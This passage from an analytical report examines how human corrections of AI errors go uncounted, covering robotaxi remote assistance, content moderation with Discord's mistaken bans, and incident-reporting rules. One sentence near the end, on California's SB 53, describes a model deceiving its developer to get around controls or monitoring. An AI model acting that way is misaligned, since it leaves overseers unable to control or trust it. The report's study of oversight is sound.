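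That argument is weakened because the December outage was not the first warning. The city has proposed testing emergency plans in joint exercises. This seems more promising than waiting for the next blackout, because an exercise could overload the agents and the hotline at the same time without trapping an ambulance.

### When the remote operator crashes

The crashes involving Tesla's remote operators became public when journalists found them in the crash data that NHTSA publishes. Lambert had counted five such crashes by October 2026.

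Each of these crashes probably followed a failure that the data do not explain. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, so unless that description is wrong, the software must already have been stuck when a person took over. The crash reports cover the collisions, but an engineer trying to prevent further takeovers would first need to know why the car could not get out of the situation alone, which Tesla's logs should show.

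Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving makes a serious crash less likely, but a remote driver with a poor view can still hit something at 8 mph. The five crashes show that remote driving can cause collisions, but not whether it is more dangerous in a given situation than leaving the car where it is until someone arrives. A fair comparison would need the number of takeovers and data on what happened to stranded cars that nobody moved.

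### Why the good corrections stay hidden

In Austin an agent gave a wrong answer, in San Francisco the answers came late, and at Tesla the person at the controls had a crash. Incidents like these become known because the remote assistance failed. If the agent in Novi had answered "Yes", the car would have waited, the stop-arm cameras would have caught only human drivers, and nobody outside Waymo would have seen any sign that its software could not tell whether a school bus had its signals on.

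Outsiders can therefore learn very little about the software from a count of incidents. Suppose one company's cars request help a million times a year and its agents get one request in 10,000 badly wrong. That makes 100 bad outcomes, of which outsiders perhaps notice ten. Another company's cars request help five million times a year, but its agents get only one request in 50,000 badly wrong. The public again sees ten incidents, although the second company's software needs help five times as often.

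Competent work did become public in two cases, each time because of something more serious. The remote agent who called 911 in Santa Monica seems to have handled the aftermath properly, and the public knows about it because the car had hit a child. Waymo's monitoring found the September 22 bus incident without outside help, but the company described it publicly only because it was part of a pattern that led to a recall.

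A single case can still show that a kind of failure is possible. In the Austin incident, a car stopped correctly, sent a remote assistant a sensible query and then broke the law because of the reply. In the San Francisco incident, the remote agents and the emergency hotline were overwhelmed at the same time. A planner might otherwise have treated these as separate risks.

Neither case shows how often such incidents happen, but each suggests what to count. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, the figure needed to turn a list of violations into a rate. To measure the agents' errors, Waymo could search its logs for every query a car sent about whether a school bus had active signals, and have a second person watch the recordings without seeing the agent's answer. That would show how many other agents had wrongly answered "No" about buses that had no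 cameras.

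## Corrections made by content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and accounts break a platform's rules. The software they use records each decision, so their corrections should be easier to count than a nurse's or a cleaner's. But the software also selects which posts they see, and a recorded decision does not always lead to anything.

### From score to decision

On a large platform, software usually examines a post before any person does. One common tool is a *classifier*, a model trained on labeled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Another tool compares uploads with a database of known illegal or harmful material. An exact comparison would miss a known image that had been cropped or recompressed, so many platforms use *perceptual hashing*. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* explains in general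 terms that the software turns the image gray, shrinks it, divides it into blocks and scores each block's brightness. The scores form a short fingerprint that leaves out color and fine detail, so pictures with similar layouts get similar fingerprints.

Both tools produce a number, and the platform sets two thresholds for it. The system acts alone above the upper threshold, for instance by removing the post or suspending the account. It does nothing below the lower one and sends everything in between to a moderator. Appeals then bring some decisions back for review. Users can challenge the removal of a post and, in the EU, a platform's refusal to act on something they reported.

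In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself, and a news outlet shared the video on Facebook. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that the automated systems of Facebook's owner, Meta, flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One moderator then found a violation and another found none. Meta's experts decided that the video broke no rule, and the company's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews difficult cases, agreed. A log could record this as one wrong flag or as 45. It would also include the decision of the moderator who agreed with the software, so anyone using the log to judge the software would need to know which decision was final.

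### What becomes of the answer

When a moderator rejects a flag, the platform can store the post, the rule, the software's score and the moderator's decision. Engineers can then use the decision as a training label. In a matching system, they could delete the faulty fingerprint from the database or list the harmless picture as an exception. If nobody makes these corrections, the moderator's decision fixes only that post, and the same picture gets flagged again when someone else posts it.

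A platform can also use the same record to evaluate the moderator. It may have a senior colleague recheck a sample of each moderator's decisions and score the moderator on how often the colleague agrees. A moderator who rightly rejects a flag from the software will score well. But a colleague who is only checking the moderator has no reason to mention that the software has made the same mistake fifty times that day.

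Some of the answers moderators give are never used as labels or scores. The post stays up, the ticket closes, and the record stays in a log until the platform deletes it.

Even a saved answer may be hard to learn from. An engineer cannot tell from "no violation" whether the classifier misread the post or the rule has since changed. In the Pakistani case, the software arguably read the words correctly, since the politician did call for hangings. The disagreement was about what the speech meant in a political crisis, which a yes-or-no label does not record.

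### Errors that moderators never see

An example with invented numbers shows how little moderators' corrections may say about a classifier. Suppose it scores 10,000 posts:

| Score | What happens | Posts | Break the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The system removes them | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Middle | A moderator decides | 700 | 280 | 420 |
| Low | They stay up | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |

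Suppose also that the moderators never make a mistake. They reject 420 of the 700 flags, an overturn rate of 60%. The software was right to pass these posts to a person despite the high overturn rate, because it was unsure about them. The errors that affected users were the 15 harmless posts the system removed and the 90 rule-breaking posts it left up. No moderator saw any of those 105 posts, so the formula for correcting an overturn rate cannot account for them.

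The errors that moderators never see may also differ in kind from the ones they correct. A newly invented slur can score close to zero because it was not in the classifier's training data. If engineers train the classifier only on moderators' answers, it may never learn to detect the slur. Robotaxi developers who learn only from requests for help face a similar problem.

Appeals and user reports bring in some of the missing cases. If users appeal five of the 15 removals and report 18 of the 90 bad posts, the platform can learn of 23 errors out of 105. The rest may go undetected for a long time. Some users will not think an appeal is worth the trouble, and a hateful post in a private group may never reach anyone who objects to it.

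Now suppose that the platform lowers the upper threshold to save money, and the system starts to remove 400 of the middle posts automatically. Of these, 230 break the rules and 170 are harmless. Moderators review the remaining 300 posts and make 250 corrections by rejecting flags, down from 420, while wrongful removals rise from 15 to 185. Although the classifier has not changed, a manager who tracked the number of corrections would conclude that it had improved, while one who tracked the overturn rate, which rose from 60% to 83%, would conclude that it had got worse.

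To find confident errors, the platform must have moderators review a random sample of the posts that the system decided alone. In the original example, checking one in ten low-scoring posts would find about nine violations, for an estimated total of 90, though chance alone could put that estimate anywhere from about 40 to 170. The check would also add 900 posts to a workload of 700. Sampling the automatic removals takes fewer hours, but it again exposes moderators to the violent and sexual material that automation was supposed to spare them.

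### Chessboards on Discord

In July 2026 Discord, a chat service with more than 90 million daily users, admitted that it had banned thousands of them over harmless pictures. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* lists chessboards, game textures and grid-shaped inventory screens from the game Minecraft among the pictures.

*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a forum post by donn, reproduces a series of X posts in which Discord explained the fault. Discord compares content with known harmful material, and a match is meant to pause the user's uploads until a member of the trust and safety team has reviewed the content. A bug banned the account instead. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but "the same bug prevented the ban from being lifted automatically". The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May until the end of June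 or the first days of July, and about 200 more over the first weekend in July.

If a fingerprint records an image as light and dark blocks, two different grids could easily have matching fingerprints. This may be what happened, but Discord has not published its algorithm, and most of the bans involved other kinds of pictures. Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologized and attributed only the 200 weekend bans to grid-like images.

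In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) describes a user who said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. Discord sent 518,399 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the year to March 2026 (Discord, 2026). In its statement on the bans, Discord did not mention whether any of the false matches led to a report, although staff had cleared the accounts.

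The statement says that a staff member "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". This is not quite accurate, because even as designed, the system pauses uploads before the review. Savannah Badalich, Discord's head of product policy, had earlier stressed the importance of keeping humans in the loop for severe decisions, according to *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg report from August 2025 reprinted by The Star. Humans did review the images during the bans and seem to have judged them correctly, but their decisions did not reach the system that controlled the accounts.

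Discord says it has reinstated everyone. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that users of X attached a note disputing this to the company's post.

### Cleared but still banned

Discord could have caught the fault by regularly counting accounts that its moderators had cleared but that were still banned for the same flag. An account should stay in that state for a few seconds at most, so the count should be near zero. Even a few dozen such accounts in the first days of May would have been a good reason to investigate.

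Discord probably had the data for this, because within days of the weekend bans it published a figure going back to May. It could hardly have done so unless its systems still held both the moderators' decisions and the status of the accounts.

The total number of bans would have been a much weaker signal. Discord reported disabling 861,627 accounts for child sexualization content, a category that includes abuse material, in the year to March 2026, or about 16,600 a week. The bug added roughly 900 to 1,600 bans a week, depending on when in May it began. If all of these fell into that category, the weekly total would have risen by 5 to 10%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

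Appeals might have given a clearer warning. Discord received about 5,900 a week in the same category over that year and granted about 8% of them. If every wrongly banned user had appealed, the number of appeals would have risen by at least 15%, and whoever handled an appeal might have noticed that a colleague had already cleared the account. Discord has not explained what happened to any such appeals.

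The moderators had little chance to notice the problem themselves, because they had no obvious reason to look at an account again after clearing it. In a log of their work, these 8,400 decisions would have looked correct.

The public eventually complained. Windows Central traces the controversy to one user's post on X claiming that Discord's system treated any square grid as malicious. Vishnevskiy's figures help explain why this took two months. The earlier bans involved all sorts of pictures, so the people banned had no way to tell that thousands of others had the same complaint. They could not discuss it on Discord, and some must have been reluctant to say elsewhere that they had been accused of sharing child abuse material. Then about 200 people lost their accounts in one weekend over images that looked alike, and they could compare their cases.

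A count of cleared accounts would have exposed the bug but not the faulty matching behind it. If uploads had only paused for a while, as Discord intended, the software would have made the same false matches and the moderators would have corrected them. The result would have been 8,400 absorbed failures, with no apology and no entry in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1585*, 2026). The bug gave outsiders a rare indication of how many mistakes the moderators were correcting. The true number may be higher, because Discord has not said whether the bug affected every false match. Discord also has not said how many matches were correct, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 8,400.

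### What moderators say about correcting AI

Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators in 2025, and all but one said that their AI tools made their jobs harder. Kevin (a pseudonym), who works for a contractor that screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that the software fails up to 70% of the time. Zhanerke Kadenova, who moderates for a big technology company through a firm in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the AI's suggestions did not match and added, "We don't even look at them."

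These are impressions rather than measurements, and they are compatible with a system that is usually right. The moderators in the example with 10,000 posts rejected 60% of the flags they saw, while 95% of the automatic removals were correct. People who work only on difficult cases will have a low opinion of the software, however well it handles the easy ones. The executives who see only the automatic removals may think too highly of it.

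Some of Kevin's corrections would not show up in an overturn rate. In one video, the software highlighted a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometers an hour. If the video broke a rule about dangerous driving, the software had flagged the right video for the wrong reason. Kevin would confirm the flag, and the record would not show the software's mistake unless he also corrected the label.

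He corrects labels even though it takes time away from more urgent problems. Kadenova's colleagues ignore the software's suggestions, which is quicker. If the platform stores both answers, it can still compare them later, but nobody on the team has to explain what was wrong.

Moderators also have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. Kevin believes his corrections are training a system that will replace him, although his bosses have never said so. He notices that several colleagues often have to review the same video and answer a long series of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a hand came down at a certain speed. His suspicion is plausible, because collecting several answers to one narrow question is a sensible way to get reliable labels. TikTok has announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in the United Kingdom.

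One correction does seem to have reached the software. Another Nigerian moderator, who used the pseudonym Peter, reports slurs that the AI has missed. After a while, his company's system began to pick up particular words, including a derogatory term in Hausa. Reports like his are especially valuable because they concern posts that the software had wrongly classified as harmless. Peter did not seem to regard this as a success, and told Bloomberg he knew then that he would soon no longer be needed.

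Appeals can bring errors in automatic removal to moderators' attention, but working conditions do not always help anyone learn from them. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, said that some of what the AI took down "just didn't make sense". He had to handle the resulting appeals while meeting a daily quota of tickets, so explaining each error would have taken time he needed for the next case. Meta replied that mistakes make up a small share of the content it removes, though a small share of a very large volume can still create a lot of work.

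The companies reasonably argue that automation can protect moderators' health. According to The Star, TikTok says that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos once automated tools took on more of them. TikTok also says its use of AI to support moderation is still at an early stage. The thirteen people who agreed to talk to a journalist may be unhappier than most, and many moderators, satisfied or not, cannot speak publicly because of confidentiality agreements.

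An older study, *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, gives a better idea of how moderators reach a decision. In the fall of 2020, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 employees of a chat platform they call FanBase. Ten had been there for seven months or less. Experienced moderators had to handle 500 tickets a week, which leaves less than five minutes for each in a 40-hour week.

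Katie Warner, who led the team on extremism, said that before judging a ticket she works out whether the user is reporting a person, a message, an image or a whole chat room, and why. This tells her what to look for. A moderator checking for spam instead reads the surrounding messages in an administrator's view, runs any link through a virus checker and bans the sender if the link is malicious. The same decision to ban can therefore rest on very different evidence, and a model trained on the decisions alone would not have access to all of it.

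Moderators do much of their reasoning in conversation. FanBase's moderators ask one another about difficult tickets in a chat room, and they must get a colleague's agreement in a separate channel before deleting a very large community. One debate about election misinformation went on for an hour or two without reaching a real conclusion, and the team warned some of the users. If the tickets recorded only "warning", an engineer reading them later would not know how uncertain the team had been.

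FanBase's staff also had more influence than contractors usually do. One of them told the researchers that the trust and safety team "makes the rules", and newer employees took part in discussions that shaped policy. That influence should make it easier for a moderator to report a recurring fault. But users submitted most of the tickets that Roberts and colleagues describe and chose their categories, so the study offers little evidence about how people correct an AI.

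### What platforms publish in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a *statement of reasons*, which includes whether the platform used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must send these statements to a public database. Platforms must also publish regular reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

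At first each company chose its own format, which made the reports hard to compare. Since July 2025 companies have had to use a template set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Platforms must report three indicators for each automated system. *Precision* is the share of the posts the system removed that had broken the rules. *Recall* is the share of all rule-breaking posts that it removed. *Accuracy* is the share of its decisions that were right.

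In the example with 10,000 posts, the system's precision is 95%, because 285 of its 300 removals were correct. Its recall is 44%, because 655 posts broke the rules. Accuracy is 98.9% if it includes the posts the system left up, which shows why accuracy is the least informative indicator when most posts are harmless. When the platform lowers its threshold, precision falls from 95% to 74%. The template would show this decline, which is not visible in the number of moderators' corrections.

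The largest platforms' first reports using this template cover July to December 2025. TikTok reported removing about 112 million pieces of content in that period, according to Social Media Today. Its automated systems handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and TikTok put the precision of these decisions at 97.6%. If that rate applies to all the automatic removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong.

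A precision figure depends on how the platform identifies wrongful removals. A platform that treats every removal as correct unless a user wins an appeal would report 98.3% in the example, because users appealed only five of the 15 wrongful removals. A platform that had moderators recheck a random sample would report something close to the true 95%. The template requires companies to explain their indicators in a column for context, and that explanation may matter more than the number.

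The reports also include the number of moderators. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than in October 2024 but slightly more than it had six months earlier. X halved its number of moderators after 2023, to 1,486. With fewer people to review posts, a platform will probably record fewer corrections, even if its software makes just as many mistakes.

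Appeals provide by far the largest public count of corrections. According to the European Commission, users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems since the law took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. This reversal rate is not the software's error rate, because people appeal mainly when they think they will win, and the template does not separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about moderators' decisions.

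Discord's report shows that reversals are hard to interpret. The company granted 21.5% of appeals about self-harm content but only 31 of 28,410 (0.1%) about violent extremism. It argues that reversals are not necessarily enforcement failures, which is reasonable, since an appeal may bring new context. But the extremism figure could mean either that the original decisions were nearly always right or that staff hardly ever changed their minds.

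Outside reviewers sometimes find the opposite error, in which a platform leaves up something it should have removed. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA. In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave reported hate speech online and overturned 70% of them, Euronews (2026) reports. The reviews covered only decisions that somebody disputed, so the percentage can't be applied to everything the platforms left up. It also doesn't distinguish posts left up by software from posts approved by a moderator.

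The centre has had less success with suspended accounts. It complains that platforms stonewall its attempts to review them, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. It would also have been little help to Discord's banned users, because Discord is not among the six services that Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists as covered.

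### The rejected flag

None of these figures includes the most ordinary correction, in which the software flags a harmless post and a moderator rejects the flag before the platform acts on the post. Because the platform has imposed no restriction, it does not have to issue a statement of reasons. The template has lines for measures taken, notices received and complaints decided, but none for rejected flags. The accuracy indicators also leave them out, because they cover only measures taken by automated means.

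This makes a large difference to how good the software looks. In the example, its precision is 95% for automatic removals alone, but 56.5% for all 1,000 posts it flagged, including the 420 that moderators cleared. Both figures are correct. The 95% figure is more useful to a person worried about losing a post, and the 56.5% figure to a person who wants to know how much the platform depends on its moderators.

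An upload pause like Discord's might appear in a platform's report, because it briefly restricts the user and the platform could count it as a measure. But the template would have no place to record a moderator's decision to lift the pause if the user had not complained. Discord (2026) puts its monthly EU users at well below 45 million, the level at which a platform must report every six months, so it reports once a year. The report covering the European share of the 2026 bans is due by the end of February 2027. It should include the bans as account restrictions, but it will not have a separate line for the moderators' decisions to clear those accounts.

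Publishing the number of automated flags that moderators reject need not be difficult. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, includes 1,648 automated flags in the DSA report for its own discussion site, along with the posts it deleted and the accounts it silenced. These categories overlap too much to show how many flags its moderators rejected, but a review tool that stores each decision could supply that number.

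A count of rejected flags alone would make a cautious platform look bad, just as a raw count of requests would for a cautious robotaxi company. If the platform also published the number of posts moderators reviewed and the precision of its automatic removals, estimated from random samples, outsiders could tell a cautious platform from one whose software had got worse.

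## What reporting rules count as a failure

Many reporting rules, like the European template for platforms, leave out errors that people correct. Most require a report when there is an outcome such as a crash, an injury or a blocked lane, and a worker who fixes a problem in time usually prevents that outcome. A few require a report when someone makes a correction. The difference can depend on a few words in a definition, and for driverless cars those words vary between agencies that regulate the same vehicles on the same streets.

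### A crash within 30 seconds

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* summarizes the latest version of the order, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Only companies named in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them in May 2026.

NHTSA's rules require companies to report a failure only if there is a crash. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency's notice about renewing the data collection, quotes the definition of a crash as "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The automated system must also have been in use during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. The company's own vehicle doesn't have to be involved in the impact. If a robotaxi brakes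 for no reason and two cars behind it collide, its operator must report the crash because the robotaxi contributed to it.

The deadline depends on the harm:

| Crash involving a driverless vehicle | Report due |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
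| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless vehicle did the striking | The 15th of the following month |
| Another vehicle hits the driverless one and causes $1,000 of damage or less | No report |

If a robotaxi scrapes a bollard, the company must report it even if the repair costs less than the $1,000 threshold, because no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA designed the threshold to exclude cases in which another vehicle bumps a stationary robotaxi. Towing counts only after a crash, so the order does not cover a robotaxi that stops working and is towed away.

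Once there has been a crash, what a worker tells the company can start its reporting deadline. Under the order, the deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which means it has received information from any source, inside or outside, in any form, including speech, whether or not it has checked the facts. It is enough for a remote assistant to tell a supervisor that a car may have clipped a mirror and cracked it. The company must then pass on important new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to look for any. A company can therefore comply without working out why the car had needed help. If it does describe what the assistant advised, it will probably do so in the narrative, one of three fields that a company may ask the agency to keep confidential.

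The 30-second window may exclude some crashes that happen during remote driving. NHTSA chose it to allow for the handover between software and human and for confusion about which is in control. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a remote driver can cover 440 feet in that time. On a literal reading, if the software counts as switched off while a person drives remotely, a crash 31 seconds after the handover need not appear in the data. Tesla has reported several crashes under remote control, so the gap may be mostly theoretical, but nobody could tell from published reports whether a crash had been left out for this reason.

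NHTSA received fourteen comments on the renewal, several of which asked for more data. The agency declined to add near misses, or cases in which the automation prevented an impact, because reporting them would mean more work for companies. That reason would apply at least as strongly to cases in which a person prevented the impact, since remote sessions presumably far outnumber emergency stops.

NHTSA can still investigate events that are not crashes. By law it can order any person to answer specific questions, and manufacturers must report a safety defect whether or not a crash has revealed it. The agency also reads news stories and complaints from vehicle owners. It used these powers in the Austin school bus case, asking Waymo what part remote assistance played even though nobody had been hit. But someone has to give the agency a reason to ask. In Austin the reason was video that reached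 the news media, and a failure that a remote assistant corrects in time seldom produces video that would attract news coverage.

### The driver's seat and the desk

California comes closer to counting corrections. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release for the rules adopted on April 28, lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking among the new measures of safety. The system failure measure applies directly to absorbed failures.

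California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that tests with a driver in the seat to report monthly on each takeover prompted by a malfunction. The report must give the time, the place and a plain-language cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and construction. The company must include every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so it cannot omit a takeover on the grounds that a simulation predicted the car would have missed a cyclist without the driver's help.

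This reporting duty depends on whether the human who steps in is in the car or remote. If the software cannot interpret a row of cones and a test driver takes the wheel, the company must report a system failure. If the car has no driver and a remote assistant tells it which lane is closed, the company does not have to report anything under this rule, even though the software failed in the same way. The state therefore stops receiving reports of these failures when a company removes its test drivers, after which the company may run a larger fleet that carries passengers.

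California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, keeps the requirement to report system failures only for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. For robotaxis, which are Level 4 and need nobody in that seat, the DMV collects reports of immobilizations instead.

### What an immobilization leaves out

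A stop in an active travel lane, however long, counts as an immobilization only if someone must retrieve the driverless car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A stop resolved by advice alone does not count, because the DMV's definition of a remote assistant explicitly excludes remote driving.

An earlier wording might have included such stops. In the January 2026 draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, California DMV replaced "requires manual intervention" with a requirement that a person drive the vehicle. Someone at a desk who clicks on a new path has arguably intervened manually, but has not driven. California DMV says it made the change for clarity and that the change "expands the definition" of manual intervention. The new wording does expand it for remote driving, which it mentions explicitly, but narrows it for remote advice, which most robotaxi companies say they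 give.

The reporting form does not quite fit the definition. It lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a vehicle may have left the lane, but a car that could be moved by command did not need a driver and was arguably never immobilized. The entry might cover a tool like Waymo's, which lets an agent prompt a car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. A cautious company might report such a case while a less cautious one might not, and the text could support either choice.

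The rest of the form would be useful after an event like the San Francisco power cut. The company must state how long the car stood there, what it tried first, whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 meters of one another. But a company fills in the form only for stops that meet the definition. If a car holds up an ambulance for ten minutes and then drives on after a remote assistant's advice, the stop doesn't meet the definition, so the company doesn't have to report the delay on this form.

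The words "active travel lane" also exclude a car that fails but reaches the curb, even if a technician has to collect it. That may be reasonable for a regulator worried about traffic, since a parked car blocks nobody, but for an engineer the breakdown is the same whether or not the car reaches the curb.

Companies in commercial service must report quarterly, even if they had no immobilizations, and must include their mileage so the DMV can calculate a rate. NHTSA dropped the federal order's requirement to file a monthly report when there was nothing to report. It also does not collect mileage through the order, which it describes as an early warning rather than a way to compare companies. Companies also send California the full content of each crash report, which could include a narrative that the public never sees. NHTSA says it could not lawfully pass that narrative to a state if it contained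 confidential business information.

### Other ways the state can find out

The hard-braking reports show that a regulator can collect possible near misses without relying on anyone to notice them. During testing, a company must report when its software brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second. The rule applies only if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report includes the type of object the software was reacting to, and one option is "no recognized object," so a car that brakes hard for nothing would stand out.

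The DMV dropped a proposal that companies also explain the cause of each braking event, because people would have had to review each one. The resulting count takes little work to produce but explains little. It covers testing, and companies include the previous year's record when they apply to offer commercial service, but the continuing reports required from deployed fleets do not include it.

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged, but doesn't have to report whether a remote assistant had given the car an answer, which an officer at the roadside could hardly know. The DMV can demand video and data after a notice, or after any credible report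 from an agency or the public.

The DMV requires applicants for a driverless vehicle permit to describe when remote assistance starts, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum communication delays. Two of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned gave him no latency figure. The DMV can learn from an application how a company expects its remote staff to cope, but not how often its cars use remote assistance the following year.

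### Two minutes or a tow truck

California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, uses a different test. Its Decision 24-11-002, from November 2024, introduced the stoppage event, which applies to stops of two minutes or more and treats remote advice as outside help. Among the rules for driverless cars, only this measure can count a long wait for a remote assistant when the car then drives on undamaged.

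The two state definitions can produce very different counts for the same evening. Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events during the San Francisco outage, and staff retrieved at least 63 cars. If the DMV's new rules had been in force and all the retrieved cars had been in travel lanes, Waymo would have reported about 63 immobilizations, or one for every 25 stoppages that the commission counted.

Waymo raises the serious objection that it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help. Whether a car "cannot proceed without outside help" depends on what would have happened if no help had come. Suppose three cars each stand still for two and a half minutes. One is in a traffic jam. Another has sent a question to an agent, but would have got around the obstacle by itself in another 20 seconds. The third would have stayed there all night without help. Only the third fits the definition,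 but it may be impossible to tell it from the second in a log of stationary cars, because the agent answered before anyone could see what the car would have done alone.

The DMV's test mostly avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether a tow truck came or a person drove the car, which is a matter of record. But the test leaves out the third car along with the other two whenever advice is enough to free it.

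A company could reduce the uncertainty without dropping any stops from the count. It could report every stop of two minutes or more, sorted by how it ended: the car moved before anyone answered, it moved after advice, a person drove it, or someone fetched it. Reviewers could watch recordings from a random sample of the stops that ended after advice, and engineers could replay some of those scenes in simulation without the agent's answer. Their estimate of how many cars had really been stuck would be imperfect, but better than assuming that all or none of them were.

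Both counts can also fall even if the driving software has not improved, because faster answers reduce stoppage events and better tools for freeing a car remotely reduce immobilizations.

### Rules for AI in general

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach.

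The Act lists software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk. Suppose the software puts a woman with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and a nurse looks at her and moves her to the top. The malfunction is not a serious incident, because it led to none of the results in the Act's definition. It would have been one if no nurse had been there to correct the ranking and the patient had died.

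The Act also requires *deployers*, the organizations that use high-risk systems, to monitor how those systems work, and this duty could apply here. If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the tool, even if nobody has been hurt. Ten corrected rankings in a month might well be such a reason. But the hospital will know about them only if the nurses report them or someone examines the logs, and the Act does not require a count of overridden decisions. Because the hospital would have to suspend the tool, it also has a motive to treat the ten corrections as unrelated if it has come to rely on the tool.

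The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. On that timetable, the incident-reporting duty does not apply to any high-risk system until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Cars are mostly exempt from these duties because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

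Older medical device law is broader and gave legislators a model for including near misses in AI rules. The EU counts an incident with a medical device as serious if it "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a device malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Under either rule, a nurse's timely correction does not by itself remove the duty to report.

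California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disasters and applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *critical safety incident* can be theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

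A fourth kind of incident does not require any harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The duty remains even if an employee catches the model and shuts it down before anything happens. SB 53 therefore covers one extreme type of absorbed failure, but it would not cover a support agent correcting a chatbot's refund.

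### Four events under each rule

The table applies these rules to four events, on the assumption that the cars were in commercial service without a driver, there were no collisions, and each rule applied where the event took place. Both stops were in a travel lane and lasted more than two minutes.

| Rule | Car passes a school bus after a wrong remote answer (Austin) | Outage stop ended by remote advice | Stop ended by towing | Moderator rejects a wrong flag before the platform acts |
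|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash order | No, without an impact | No | No, without an impact | Not covered |
| DMV system failure | No, without a person in the driver's seat | No | No | Not covered |
| DMV immobilization | No, the car drove on | No | Yes | Not covered |
| DMV police notice | Yes, if an officer sees it and issues one | Only if an officer treats it as a violation | Only if an officer treats it as a violation | Not covered |
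| Utilities commission stoppage event | Only if the car had waited two minutes | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| EU AI Act serious incident | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | No | No | No |

The towed car has two clear entries, the most of any event. It is also the event outsiders would be most likely to hear about without any rule, because a tow truck in a traffic lane is easy to see.

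The Austin entry depends on whether someone witnessed the incident. The answer would be the same even if seven children had been waiting to cross, because no agency's definition includes how close the car came to hurting someone. Even a police notice would record only that a car with its automated system engaged had passed a bus. The DMV would have to ask for more information to learn that the software had stopped correctly and a person had told it to continue.

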